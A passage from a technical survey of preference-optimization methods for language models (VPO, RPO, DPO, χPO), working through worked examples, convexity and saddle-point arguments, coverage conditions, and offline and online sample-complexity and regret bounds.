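Xie and colleagues write their method in the last form, where the optimistic term has a plus sign. Zhang and colleagues maximize over policies, so the same term has a minus sign in their formula.

The weights also differ in scale. Cen and colleagues sum the likelihood loss over the comparisons, while Liu and colleagues average it, so for N comparisons, α in the first formula corresponds to α/N in the second. Xie and colleagues sum the added term over all rounds so far, so their coefficient times the number of rounds corresponds to αβ.

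In the policy form, E_cal[log π] equals minus the KL divergence from π_cal to π, up to a constant. The offline loss penalizes this divergence, which pulls the policy towards π_cal, while the online loss rewards it and pushes the policy away. Zhang and colleagues point out that the arguments are in the opposite order to those in the usual RLHF penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref). The order matters most for rare answers. KL(π_cal ‖ π) becomes infinite if π assigns zero probability to any answer that π_cal can give, so the offline policy has to keep all of those answers. The online loss has no lower limit as the probability of such an answer approaches zero. Each time the policy cuts that probability by a factor of 100, the term falls by 4.6·αβ times the answer's probability under π_cal.

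Liu and colleagues show from the gradients that changing β cannot replace the new term. In the DPO gradient, β affects only the size of the step for each pair. The imitation gradient points in a different direction and can act on answers that appear in no comparison.

For the online sign, Zhang and colleagues take π_cal = π_ref and rewrite the gradient as an average over the policy's own answers, each weighted by π_ref/π. An answer that the policy gives half as often as π_ref does has weight 2. The optimistic term therefore pushes down hardest on answers whose probability is already lowest relative to π_ref. This frees probability for other answers, but the term does not direct it to any untested answer in particular.

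For offline learning, Cen and colleagues suggest setting π_cal either to π_ref, to keep the policy close to the model as it was before preference training, or to the distribution of winning answers in the dataset. Liu and colleagues require at least that the data cover the baseline policy, and in their experiments they also use the winning answers. Both online papers compute the term on answers from π_ref. Zhang and colleagues reset π_ref to the newest policy after each round, so from the second round on, their term pushes the model away from its latest answers. The reset departs from the condition that π_cal stay fixed.

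### Three answers, one of them untested

A prompt has three possible answers, a, b and c. The reference policy gives each with probability 1/3, and β = 1. People have compared a with b four times, and a won three times. Nobody has compared c with anything.

Maximum likelihood sets the reward gap between a and b at log 3, about 1.10, but does not determine c's reward. In DPO terms, the policy must give a three times as often as b, but it may give c with any probability from 0 to 1. The table lists three rewards, calibrated with a uniform π_cal, that all have a likelihood loss of 2.25. The value term has weight α = 3.

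| Rewards of a, b, c | Best policy for a, b, c | J* | Offline loss, ℓ + 3J* | Online loss, ℓ − 3J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55, 0.45, −2 | 0.73, 0.24, 0.02 | 0.76 | 4.53 | −0.03 |
| 0.55, −0.55, 0 | 0.52, 0.17, 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.54 | 1.95 |
| −0.45, −1.55, 2 | 0.08, 0.03, 0.90 | 1.01 | 5.28 | −0.78 |

All three rewards fit the comparisons equally well, but the value term distinguishes them. The offline loss is lowest for the reward whose best policy is closest to uniform, and the online loss is lowest for the reward that rates c highest.

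The exact offline solution takes a few lines. With uniform π_cal, αβ times each answer's share is 1, so the loss over policies, apart from constants, is

−4 log π(a) − 2 log π(b) − log π(c) + 4 log(π(a) + π(b)).

Let s be the probability of a and b together, and p the share of a within it. The loss becomes

−4 log p − 2 log(1 − p) − 2 log s − log(1 − s),

which is smallest at p = 4/6 and s = 2/3. The policy gives a, b and c with probabilities 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9. For a and b, the pessimistic term has the same effect as two more comparisons, one won by each. It shrinks the reward gap from log 3 to log 2, at a small cost in fit: the likelihood loss rises from 2.25 to 2.32.

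A general rule stands behind these numbers. For a single prompt and a policy that can take any probabilities, setting the derivative of the offline loss to zero gives

π(y) = π_cal(y) + [W(y) − Ŵ(y)]/α,

where W(y) is the number of comparisons y has won and Ŵ(y) the number it should have won according to the fitted reward. Here a has won 3 against a prediction of 8/3, so its probability is 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9. For b the correction is −1/9. As c has no comparisons, both of its counts are zero, and its probability is exactly its share of π_cal, for every α > 0.

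So α controls how far the data can move the tested answers, and π_cal alone determines what happens to the untested ones. If π_cal is instead the distribution of winners, a, b and c have probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 0. The solution then has the same probabilities, including 0 for the untested answer c, because they already predict three wins for a and one for b.

Of the two pessimistic policies, the one with uniform π_cal gives c a third of the time even if c is a terrible answer, while the one that imitates winners never gives c even if it is the best. For offline use, never giving c is the easier error to accept, since the data contain no evidence that c is good. The uniform choice also violates Liu and colleagues' requirement that the data cover the baseline. A neural network won't follow the rule exactly, because training on one answer also changes the probabilities of similar ones.

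Online, with uniform π_cal, the problem has no solution unless we limit the rewards, here to between −2 and 2. The loss is then lowest when the rewards for a, b and c are about −0.39, −1.61 and 2, and the optimal policy gives these answers with probabilities 0.08, 0.02 and 0.89. Because the online version is optimistic, c, which nobody has tried, gets the highest reward allowed.

The next round tests that assumption. If c loses to a even once, the rewards that minimize the online loss switch to 2, 0 and −2, and the policy gives answer a 87 percent of the time. This self-correction makes optimism safe when new data keep arriving. How soon that comparison happens depends on how the algorithm forms pairs. VPO draws both answers from the current policy, so 80 percent of the pairs would compare c with itself and only 19 percent would compare it with a or b. Xie and colleagues draw one answer from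 the current policy and the other from π_ref, which in this example raises the share of pairs that compare c with a or b to 63 percent.

### Why the two problems are not equally hard

In reinforcement learning, pessimism had been harder to compute than optimism, but with VPO it is easier. The KL penalty gives the best policy for any reward in closed form, so VPO doesn't need to search over policies within its search over rewards. This leaves a single minimization, whose difficulty depends on the sign.

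For a fixed policy, J(r,π) is a linear function of r plus a constant. J*(r) is the maximum of these functions over all policies, which makes it convex in r. The likelihood loss is also convex in r. Offline VPO adds J*(r) and this loss, so its objective is convex in r, and also in the weights θ when the reward is linear in θ. Every local minimum is then a global one, and standard methods will find it. The same convexity supports the saddle-point argument that connects offline VPO to the worst-case rule. A neural network's reward is not linear in its weights, so real language models lose this guarantee even in the offline problem.

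Online, VPO subtracts one convex function from another, so the result can have several local minima or none. It can have none because the advantage over π_cal has no upper limit, though it is never below zero, its value when the best policy equals π_cal. In the three-answer example, setting c's reward to R and lowering the other two by R/2 each keeps the gap between those two, so the fit to the comparisons stays the same. But J* grows roughly like R, so the online loss falls without limit, however small α is.

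If an answer has lost some comparisons, the likelihood term adds about one unit of loss per lost comparison for each unit its reward is raised far above the winner's, which outweighs a small α. But almost every possible answer of a language model is untested, so c is the typical case. The online theorem of Cen and colleagues assumes that the reward weights stay below a fixed size C, but their printed algorithm minimizes over all policies without this limit. When someone trains a real model, the limit has to come from the network's own constraints and the finite number of training steps.

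Limiting the rewards gives the problem a solution, but finding it can still be hard. With rewards between −2 and 2, the online loss in the three-answer example is lowest, at −0.79, for the reward that favours c. There is another local minimum, with a loss of −0.63, where the rewards for a, b and c are 2, 0 and −2. Gradient descent in small steps from equal rewards ends at this second minimum, where the policy chooses answer a 87 percent of the time and answer c only 2 percent.

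The reason lies in the gradient of the value term. For a calibrated reward, its component for answer y is π_r(y) − π_cal(y). Online training therefore raises the reward of any answer the policy already gives more often than π_cal does, and lowers the rest. At the start the policy equals π_cal and the term has no effect. The comparisons then raise a and lower b. The rise adds more to the total exp(r) than the fall removes, so c's share drops slightly below 1/3, and from there the value term drives it further down. The exact minimizer of the online loss tries the unknown answer, while the training path leads away from it. (Papers from 2025 and 2026 dispute on wider grounds whether the bonus explores.)

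Xie and colleagues note that theorists had long considered this kind of optimism, over all hypotheses at once, computationally intractable. They show that for language models it requires adding one term to the DPO loss. This makes the objective easy to write down, and computing its gradient takes little compute. But their algorithm, like VPO, still requires the exact minimizer in each round, and with the online sign, gradient descent may not find it, even when rewards are linear.

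### Token by token

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the derivation carries over to that description. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and each token earns a reward. The Bradley–Terry model compares the total rewards of two answers. Let V(s) be the highest regularized value that a policy can still collect from state s. For any answer to prompt x, Cen and colleagues use the identity

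total reward = V(x) + β·(sum over tokens of log(π_r/π_ref)).

V(x) takes the place of β log Z(r,x). It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons, and one can again average it over answers from π_cal. The tokens' log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole answer, so the loss and the training code stay the same. The identity relies on each token fully determining the next state. When the rewards along an answer are summed, the value of each intermediate state is then added once and subtracted once, leaving only V(x). If chance also influenced the next state, part of these values would remain and differ between answers. Xie and colleagues build their analysis on this token-level view, and their guarantee extends to any task with a random starting point in which each action has a fixed outcome, even if the learner does not know the outcomes.

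## The offline guarantees: linear rewards and general reward classes

With the minus sign, VPO fits one reward that matches the comparisons and has a low optimal value, then uses the best policy for that reward. The pessimistic rule from offline reinforcement learning instead evaluates each policy under the reward least favourable to it. The two rules can choose different policies, because the best policy for one low-valued reward could do badly under another reward that fits equally well. Mei and colleagues prove that the rules agree under a convexity condition.

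### Why the minus sign is pessimism

Write the offline objective as a function of both the reward and the policy:

F(r,π) = ℓ(r,D) + α·J(r,π).

VPO's fitted reward r̂ minimizes the largest value that F(r,π) takes over all policies, and π̂ is the policy that attains this value for r̂. Lemma 1 of Mei and colleagues says that the pair is a saddle point. For every other reward r and policy π,

F(r̂,π) ≤ F(r̂,π̂) ≤ F(r,π̂).

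The left inequality holds because π̂ is optimal for r̂. The right one means that r̂ is also the worst reward for a fixed π̂, the one that minimizes F(r,π̂). This needs a proof because VPO finds r̂ by minimizing ℓ + α·J*, where the policy adapts to the reward. A small change in the reward also changes the best policy, but the policy change has no first-order effect on the value because the policy was already optimal. The gradients of J*(r) and J(r,π̂) are therefore equal at r̂. No small step from r̂ lowers ℓ + α·J*, so none lowers F(r,π̂) to first order. Since F(r,π̂) is convex in r, r̂ is its global minimizer.

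It follows that π̂ is the policy with the highest value of

min over r of [ J(r,π) + ℓ(r,D)/α ].

This is a worst-case value over rewards, with a penalty for fitting the data badly. One can also write it as the lowest J(r,π) among all rewards whose loss is within some margin of the minimum. The margin depends on π and α, and VPO does not need to compute it.

In the three-answer example from the previous section, a had beaten b in three of four comparisons, nobody had tested c, π_cal was uniform, and VPO with α = 3 and β = 1 gave a, b and c with probabilities 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9. Rewards that put c far below or far above a and b fit these comparisons equally well. If a policy gives c more than a third of the time, its worst-case value has no lower limit because c's reward could be arbitrarily low. If it gives c less than a third of the time, there is still no lower limit, because c's reward could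 be arbitrarily high and calibration would then force the rewards of a and b down. Only a policy that gives c exactly a third of the time has a finite worst case.

Among those policies, the one VPO chooses has its worst case when a's reward exceeds b's by log 2, where the loss is 0.07 above the minimum. A policy that gives a with probability 2/3 and never gives b has its worst case when the two rewards are equal, where the loss is 0.52 above the minimum. The more a policy's value depends on a being better than b, the wider the implicit set of rewards over which its worst case is taken.

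The proof also requires the set of candidate rewards to be convex, so that r̂ can move a little towards any other candidate without leaving the set. The set of all calibrated rewards and the set of calibrated linear rewards are both convex. The rewards that a neural network of fixed size can represent do not form a convex set, because a network of that size generally can't represent the average of two such rewards.

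An extreme example shows how VPO can choose a poor policy. Answer s has beaten c once and d once, and the reward model can represent only two rewards for s, c and d: (1, 2, −3) and (1, −3, 2). With β = 1 and a uniform π_ref, both have a loss of 1.33 and an optimal value of 1.22, so VPO could pick either. If it picks the first, its policy gives c 73 percent of the time, and that policy's value is −2.39 if the second reward is the true one. A policy that gives s 69 percent of the time and splits the rest equally between c and d has a value of 0.27 under both rewards. This policy is optimal for the average of the two rewards, (1, −0.5, −0.5). VPO would have chosen that average if the model could represent it, because it fits the data better than either reward and has a lower optimal value.

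### The guarantee for linear rewards

Theorem 2 of Mei and colleagues assumes that the reward is θ·φ(x,y), where φ(x,y) is a fixed list of d features with length at most 1. The true and the fitted weights, θ* and θ̂, have length at most C, and N is the number of comparisons. Let Σ_D be the average of ΔΔᵀ over the comparisons, where Δ is the difference between the features of the two answers. For any vector v, define

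‖v‖_D = √( vᵀ(Σ_D + I/N)⁻¹v ).

This is large if v points in a direction in which the compared answers seldom differed. Let φ̄(π) be the average features of answers from π, and π* the best policy for the true reward. With α = √N, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

J*(r*) − J(r*,π̂) ≤ constant × [ C₁·‖φ̄(π*)‖_D + C₂ ] / √N,

where

C₁ = e^C·( √(d + log(1/δ)) + κ_D ) + C,

C₂ = e^C·κ_D² + C·κ_D + 1,

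κ_D = ‖φ̄(π̂) − φ̄(π_cal)‖_D.

As long as the two norms stay the same, four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

The proof splits the gap into three parts:

- J(r*,π*) − J(r̂,π*), the amount by which r̂ underestimates the value of the best policy
- J(r̂,π*) − J(r̂,π̂), which is never positive, because π̂ is optimal for r̂
- J(r̂,π̂) − J(r*,π̂), the amount by which r̂ overrates the learned policy

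In the underestimate, the KL penalties cancel, leaving φ̄(π*)·(θ* − θ̂), which is at most ‖φ̄(π*)‖_D times the size of the error in the weights. Sampling noise in the maximum-likelihood estimate contributes about e^C·√((d + log(1/δ))/N) to that error, by a lemma of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, and the value term shifts the estimate by about another e^C·α·κ_D/N.

The saddle point limits the overrating. Rearranging F(r̂,π̂) ≤ F(r*,π̂) gives

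J(r̂,π̂) − J(r*,π̂) ≤ [ ℓ(r*,D) − ℓ(r̂,D) ] / α.

A wrong reward can fit the data better than the true one by chance, but the gap grows only with d and the logarithm of N. Dividing this gap by α = √N makes it small. A larger α would shrink it further but distort the weights more, and √N balances the two effects.

The factor e^C arises because large reward gaps are hard to distinguish using comparisons. The better answer wins 98.2 percent of the time at a gap of 4 and 99.3 percent at a gap of 5, so distinguishing the two takes many comparisons. The exponent should be 2C, because rewards between −C and C can differ by 2C. Mei and colleagues use 2C at the corresponding step of their online proof.

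### Which policies the data must cover

The norm ‖φ̄(π*)‖_D depends only on the optimal policy and the data, as does the bound for the lower-bound rule in the background section. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) derives such guarantees for pessimistic methods in general.

κ_D breaks this pattern because it depends on the learned policy. Nobody knows it before training, and it can be large even if the data cover the optimal policy perfectly. The only general limit that Mei and colleagues give uses λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D, which measures how much the compared answers varied in the direction where they varied least. Their proof shows that

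κ_D ≤ 2/√(λ_min + 1/N),

although the theorem prints the looser limit 4/(λ_min + 1/N). To keep λ_min away from zero, the comparisons must vary in every direction, which amounts to covering every policy. But with data that good, pessimism is hardly needed. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bounds the loss of a greedy policy, which simply trusts the fitted reward, by the largest error over all candidate answers, and that error is small when the data cover everything.

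The limit on κ_D is also numerically weak. If C = 1 and λ_min = 0.01, κ_D can be as large as 20 and C₂ is about 1,100. Even if the unspecified constant is 1, the C₂ part of the bound falls below 0.1 only after about 120 million comparisons. When λ_min is zero, the limit grows like 2√N, and the resulting bound gets worse with more data.

This happens in the simplest case, where each answer has its own feature, as in the three-answer example. Every comparison then raises one feature and lowers another, so the entries of each feature difference add up to zero, and λ_min is zero no matter how good the data are. For the same reason, ‖φ̄(π*)‖_D grows like √N and cancels the 1/√N in front, so the theorem, read literally, guarantees nothing here.

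Most of this weakness comes from the proof, not the method. Every calibrated reward averages zero under π_cal, so replacing φ̄(π*) with φ̄(π*) − φ̄(π_cal) leaves the expected reward unchanged and removes the part that cannot be learned from comparisons. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) subtracts a reference policy for this reason. Its bound for linear rewards depends on how well the data cover one chosen comparison policy and has no term for the learned policy, but its method uses an explicit confidence set.

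κ_D can also be far below its general upper bound. In the three-answer example, VPO gives the untested answer exactly as often as π_cal does, so the two policies differ only in how they divide the remaining probability between a and b, which the data cover. If a keeps winning three quarters of the comparisons, κ_D tends to 1/6 as N grows, while the general bound goes to infinity.

The published proof has a sign error. The inequality for the overrated policy should contain ℓ(r*,D) − ℓ(r̂,D), but the proof has ℓ(r̂,D) − ℓ(r*,D). The terms with κ_D in C₂ come only from bounding this reversed difference, so they disappear when the sign is corrected, leaving a term of order d·log N. The correction doesn't remove κ_D from C₁, but a different argument does.

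### Regularized preference optimization

Liu and colleagues use that argument in their analysis of regularized preference optimization (RPO). They start from the worst-case rule and derive the training loss from it. Their baseline policy π_base has the same role as π_cal. In the notation used here, the rule chooses the policy with the highest value of

min over r of [ E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + ℓ(r,D)/α ].

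The reward class can be any class that contains the true reward and whose rewards all take values between 0 and R. The guarantee depends on the size of the class through a covering number M, the number of rewards needed for every reward in the class to be very close to one of them. For linear rewards, log M is roughly d·log N.

To measure coverage, let e_r be the error that a reward r makes on the gap between two answers, meaning the true gap minus the gap under r. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

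c(π) = max over r of E_{π,base}[e_r] / √( E_data[e_r²] ),

or zero if this is negative. The numerator compares an answer from π with one from π_base, and the denominator compares pairs like those in the dataset. If c(π) = 5, a reward with a typical error of 0.1 on the data can underrate π relative to the baseline by at most 0.5. The definition comes from a 2023 paper by Zhan and colleagues, and *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) also adopts it for preference optimization.

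The value of c(π) depends on the baseline. Suppose all comparisons are between responses a and b, and π always gives a. If the baseline is the distribution of winners, with a at 3/4 and b at 1/4, c(π) is 1/4. If the baseline is uniform over a, b and a third response c, c(π) is infinite, because the data do not restrict the reward of c and the comparison between π and the baseline depends on that reward.

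Theorem 5.3 sets β = 1/√N and

α = √(24·N·log(M/δ)) / (1 + e^R)².

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy π̂ satisfies, for a policy π with finite c(π),

E_π[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ { √6·(1 + e^R)²·(c(π)² + 1)·√log(M/δ) + 4·E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)] } / (4√N).

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the learned policy. To see why, call the quantity that the rule maximizes the policy's score. The true reward is one of the candidates in the minimum, so π̂'s score is at most its true regularized advantage over the baseline plus ℓ(r*,D)/α. The rule chose π̂, so its score is also at least as high as π's. Combining the two gives

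E_π[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ max over r of { E_{π,base}[e_r] + [ℓ(r*,D) − ℓ(r,D)]/α } + β·E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

Now let z be the typical error of r on the data, √(E_data[e_r²]). The reward can underrate π by at most c(π)·z. But an error of that size also worsens its fit, by at least 2N·z²/(1 + e^R)⁴ minus an allowance of 3·log(M/δ) for luck. The benefit to the adversary grows like z and the cost like z², so the worst case is a moderate z, and the bound becomes

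c(π)²·α·(1 + e^R)⁴/(8N) + 3·log(M/δ)/α + β·E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

As α grows, the first term increases and the second decreases, so Liu and colleagues choose α to balance them. The same reasoning applies to VPO with linear rewards if θ is restricted to length at most C, because VPO's policy then solves the same worst-case problem. Its guarantee can therefore require coverage only of π*.

The constants are still far from practical. For R = 4, the factor (1 + e^R)² is about 3,100. If c(π) = 1 and log(M/δ) = 100, the term containing this factor falls below 0.4, a tenth of the reward range, only after nine billion comparisons. Much of this comes from a loose estimate of the logistic function's smallest slope. Between −4 and 4, that slope is 0.0177, and using this value would reduce the factor from 3,100 to 57 and the number of comparisons from nine billion to three million.

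Liu and colleagues also let β shrink as the data grow, because they measure success by expected reward without the KL penalty, whereas VPO's theorem keeps β constant. When the comparison losses are summed, the imitation loss has weight αβ. In Liu and colleagues' theorem, this weight barely depends on N and is about 3.5 when R = 1 and log(M/δ) = 100. In VPO's theorem, it grows like √N, which is still slower than the number of comparisons, N.

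Liu and colleagues also extend the guarantee to prompts from a new distribution. The bound on the gap to the best policy is then multiplied by the largest ratio of a prompt's new frequency to its old one. For example, the bound triples if the largest increase is a prompt becoming three times as common as in training, and it doesn't cover prompts absent from training.

### From the worst case to an SFT loss

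If one can swap the order of the two searches in the worst-case rule, the inner search is for the best policy under a fixed reward, and that policy has a closed form. The derivation in the previous section then gives the DPO loss plus an SFT loss on answers from π_base.

Theorem 5.6 gives conditions for the swap. The reward class must be compact, and the objective must be "convex-like" on it, meaning that for any two rewards in the class and any weighting of them, some reward in the class has an objective no higher than the weighted average for all policies at once. Every convex class has this property, including the class of linear rewards of limited size. Under these conditions, Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem shows that both orders give the same value. Both orders also give the same policy, because the KL penalty makes the best policy for each reward unique. The two-reward class, where the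 orders gave different policies, is not convex-like.

Theorem 5.3 holds for non-convex reward classes, but only for the worst-case rule, which nobody can run on a language model. The guarantee also covers the loss that people can train, but only if the class is convex-like.

Where the conditions hold, the SFT loss guards against gains over the baseline that the data do not support. When the preferred answers are the baseline, the extra term requires no additional computation because the DPO loss already uses their log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues argue that this choice also satisfies the coverage condition if the preferred answers cover the policy one wants to match and the answers in each pair are close enough in quality that either could have won.

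The single-comparison example from the background section shows what the term adds. DPO ruled out b but didn't determine how to divide the probability between a, whose true reward is 1, and the untested c, whose true reward is 0, so the expected reward could be anything from just above 0 to 1. When the preferred answer is the baseline, the SFT loss adds a multiple of −log π(a), and the only solution is to always give a.

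With π_ref as the baseline instead, and α = β = 1, the policy gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. Its expected reward is 0.79, compared with 0.675 for π_ref. Both baselines determine the probability of c, which DPO leaves open, but imitating winners doesn't protect against noise in the comparison. With these rewards, b would have won 38 percent of the time, and in those cases RPO would always have given b.

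| | VPO (Theorem 2) | RPO (Theorem 5.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rewards | Linear in d fixed features | Any class with a finite covering number; the trainable loss also needs it to be convex-like |
| Measure of success | Regularized value, β constant | Expected reward, β = 1/√N |
| Learned policy competes with | The best policy for the true reward | Any policy that the data cover |
| Data must cover | The best policy and, through κ_D, the learned one | The policy to compete with, relative to π_base |
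| Weight α | √N | √N times a factor for the size and range of the rewards |
| Rate | 1/√N | 1/√N |

### Weaker conditions and faster rates

Within two months, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) objected that without the convexity condition, DPO plus an SFT loss has no guarantee based on the coverage of a single policy. Huang and colleagues conclude that the combination is not enough to prevent overoptimization. Their result concerns the worst case over policy classes. A large network may come close to representing the average of two of its own rewards, but neither Mei and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measure how close. Until someone closes this gap, the theory cannot support the method for real language models. Optimism avoids the problem because it maximizes over both the reward and the policy, and the order of two maximizations can always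 be swapped. Huang and colleagues note that the online guarantee of Xie and colleagues therefore needs no convexity.

Huang and colleagues propose a different remedy, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), which keeps the DPO loss but replaces each log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). This corresponds to adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty, and the χ² penalty rises much faster for answers that π_ref rarely gives. If a policy gives an answer 100 times as often as π_ref does, the ratio is 100 but its logarithm is only 4.6. The average of this ratio over the policy's own answers is also a standard measure of how badly the data cover the policy, so the χ² penalty tracks uncertainty more closely than KL does. The resulting guarantee depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy. It does not need a convex class, but it relies on the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, which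 may be circular, they prove that no method can have a guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

Faster rates are possible when the objective includes the KL penalty. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove that about 1/ε samples are enough to come within ε of the best regularized value, while VPO's theorem needs about 1/ε². Their result requires coverage of only the optimal policy, and they extend it to learning from comparisons.

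The formula for the regularized value from the background section explains the difference. The learned policy π̂ falls short of the best policy π* in value by β·E[KL(π̂ ‖ π*)], and the KL divergence between two similar policies grows with the square of the error in the reward. Suppose two answers are equally likely under π_ref, β = 1 and the true reward gap is 1. If the estimated gap improves from 1.2 to 1.1, the error halves and the loss in value falls to about a quarter, from 0.0037 to 0.0010. Since reward errors shrink like 1/√N, the loss shrinks like 1/N. VPO's proof bounds the loss by the error rather than its square, so its bound shrinks only like 1/√N. If the data cover every direction, the same formula gives VPO a rate of 1/N, as it does for plain maximum likelihood.

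To get this rate when the data cover only the optimal policy, Zhao and colleagues use a different estimator, so their proof does not transfer to VPO or RPO. They fit the reward by least squares and subtract an explicit penalty from each answer's reward. The penalty is proportional to how far two candidate rewards can disagree on that answer while agreeing on the data. For neural networks, one has to approximate this quantity, which is the step VPO was meant to avoid.

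It also does not improve the rate for expected reward without the penalty, which requires at least about 1/ε² samples. The fast bound is of order 1/(βN), so a smaller β weakens it, and RPO's choice of β = 1/√N returns it to 1/√N. Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, likewise prove a sample requirement of order 1/ε² for a method that learns a value function from comparisons of whole trajectories, and describe this rate as optimal.

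Work from 2026 extends the fast rates but still requires coverage. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* treats the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, the same order as in VPO's imitation term. That paper makes the divergence part of the objective, whereas VPO uses it only to bias its reward estimate. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* describes coverage of the optimal policy as necessary and sufficient for learning in this setting.

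That requirement can be severe. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound for every purely offline preference learner, including DPO, and cites earlier proofs that the number of comparisons needed can be about as large as the coverage ratio between the optimal policy and the starting one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can give an answer up to e^(1/β) times as often as π_ref, or about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. Pessimism keeps a learner from favoring answers that the data do not support, but it cannot identify a good answer that rarely appears in the data.

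## The online guarantee for linear rewards

A learner that can request new comparisons can look for such answers. In each round t, online VPO draws two answers to a prompt from its current policy π_t and adds their comparison to the dataset D. It then finds the calibrated reward r that minimizes ℓ(r,D) − α·J*(r), and uses the best policy for that reward in round t + 1.

Theorem 1 of Mei and colleagues bounds the regret of this procedure. As in the offline theorem, the reward is θ·φ(x,y), with d features of length at most 1. The true weights θ* and the fitted weights θ_t of every round have length at most C, so all rewards lie between −C and C. Let κ be the largest ratio π_cal(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and answers. If

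α = e^(−2C − C/β)·√( T/(κ·d·log T) ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over T rounds is at most

e^(2C + C/β)·√(κdT),

apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore falls like 1/√T, as it does for linear bandits where the learner sees numerical scores. The cost of seeing only comparisons is in the factor in front.

If π_cal is π_ref, κ is 1. Otherwise, κ can be enormous, because it is a maximum over whole texts. For example, if each token in some 100-token answer is twice as likely under π_cal as under π_ref, κ is at least 2^100, or about 10^30. The examples in the rest of this section use κ = 1.

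### Splitting the regret

The proof adapts the one for MEX. Let r_t be the reward fitted before round t. Since π_t is the best policy for r_t, J*(r_t) equals J(r_t,π_t), and the regret of round t is

J*(r*) − J(r*,π_t) = [J*(r*) − J*(r_t)] + [J(r_t,π_t) − J(r*,π_t)].

The first bracket, the shortfall, is how far the optimal value under the fitted reward falls below the true optimal value. The value term limits it. The second bracket, the overrating, is how much the fitted reward overestimates the value of the policy in use, and new data limit it. The two-armed learner that abandoned the better arm had a shortfall of 0.3 in every round and no overrating, so its own data were always consistent with its fitted reward.

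For the shortfall, compare r_t with the true reward. The objective is no higher at r_t than at r*, and rearranging gives

J*(r*) − J*(r_t) ≤ [ℓ(r*,D) − ℓ(r_t,D)]/α.

Kumar and Becker's argument uses the same inequality. They needed only that a wrong model cannot beat the true one by much on past data. The regret proof also uses the fact that a wrong reward usually fits worse, and it measures how much worse with the squared Hellinger distance. For two win probabilities p and q, this is

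1 − √(pq) − √((1−p)(1−q)),

which is 0 when they agree and at most 1. Write h_s(r) for the average distance between the win probabilities under r and under r*, over pairs of answers from π_s. If there are m candidate rewards, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

ℓ(r*,D) − ℓ(r_t,D) ≤ 2 log(m/δ) − 2·[h_1(r_t) + … + h_{t−1}(r_t)].

Suppose a reward predicts that one answer beats another 88 percent of the time, when each really wins half the time. The distance is 0.09 per comparison. With a million candidate rewards and δ = 0.05, the allowance for luck, 2 log(m/δ), is 34. After about 180 such comparisons, the wrong reward can no longer fit the data better than the true one, so it could be chosen only if its optimal value were higher.

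### Why overrating cannot go on

The KL penalties cancel in the overrating, which leaves (θ_t − θ*)·v_t, where v_t is the average feature vector of answers from π_t. A reward could fit all earlier rounds and still be badly wrong about v_t, but only if v_t points in a direction that the earlier rounds hardly touched. The elliptical potential lemma limits how often this can happen. Define

V_t = I + v_1v_1ᵀ + … + v_{t−1}v_{t−1}ᵀ and u_t = v_tᵀV_t⁻¹v_t.

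The number u_t measures how new the direction of v_t is. It has the same form as the exploration bonus in linear bandits, but it appears only in the proof, and VPO never computes it.

If a policy keeps returning to one direction with vectors of length 1, u_t is 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. A learner that cycles through ten perpendicular directions for 10,000 rounds accumulates a total of about 75, although each round could in principle have contributed 1. The lemma states that for any sequence of vectors of length at most 1, the total is at most

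N = 2d·log(1 + T/d),

which is 138 in this example. A space with d dimensions runs out of new directions.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects newness to error:

[(θ_t − θ*)·v_t]² ≤ u_t·( 4C² + Σ_{s<t} [(θ_t − θ*)·v_s]² ).

The overrating in round t is large only if the direction is new or the fitted reward is also wrong about the policies of earlier rounds. The total overrating across all rounds is at most the square root of N times the sum of the bracketed terms on the right.

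### Balancing the two parts

The likelihood penalizes errors in win probabilities, while the sum above contains errors in average rewards. Mei and colleagues connect them through

[(θ_t − θ*)·v_s]² ≤ G·h_s(r_t), with G = 2·(3 + e^(2C))²·e^(2C/β)·κ.

Both exponential factors enter here. Now let E be the sum of h_s(r_t) over all rounds t and all earlier rounds s. The total shortfall is at most 2T·log(m/δ)/α − 2E/α, and the total overrating is at most √(NGE) + 2C√(NT). Errors on past data thus increase the bound on the overrating and lower the bound on the shortfall. Whatever E is, √(NGE) − 2E/α never exceeds αNG/8, so

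regret ≤ 2T·log(m/δ)/α + αNG/8 + 2C√(NT).

This is the bound of Mei and colleagues, up to constants. A small α makes the first term large, because the learner gives too little weight to optimistic rewards. A large α makes the second term large, because the learner keeps rewards that past comparisons contradict. The two terms are equal at α = 4·√(T·log(m/δ)/(NG)), where their sum is √(N·G·log(m/δ)·T). The factor e^(2C + C/β) comes from the square root of G.

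### The factor e^(2C)

As in the offline bound, this factor comes from the nearly flat ends of the logistic curve. The proof converts an error in win probability into an error in reward by dividing by the curve's slope, which is about e^(−2C) at the largest possible gap, 2C.

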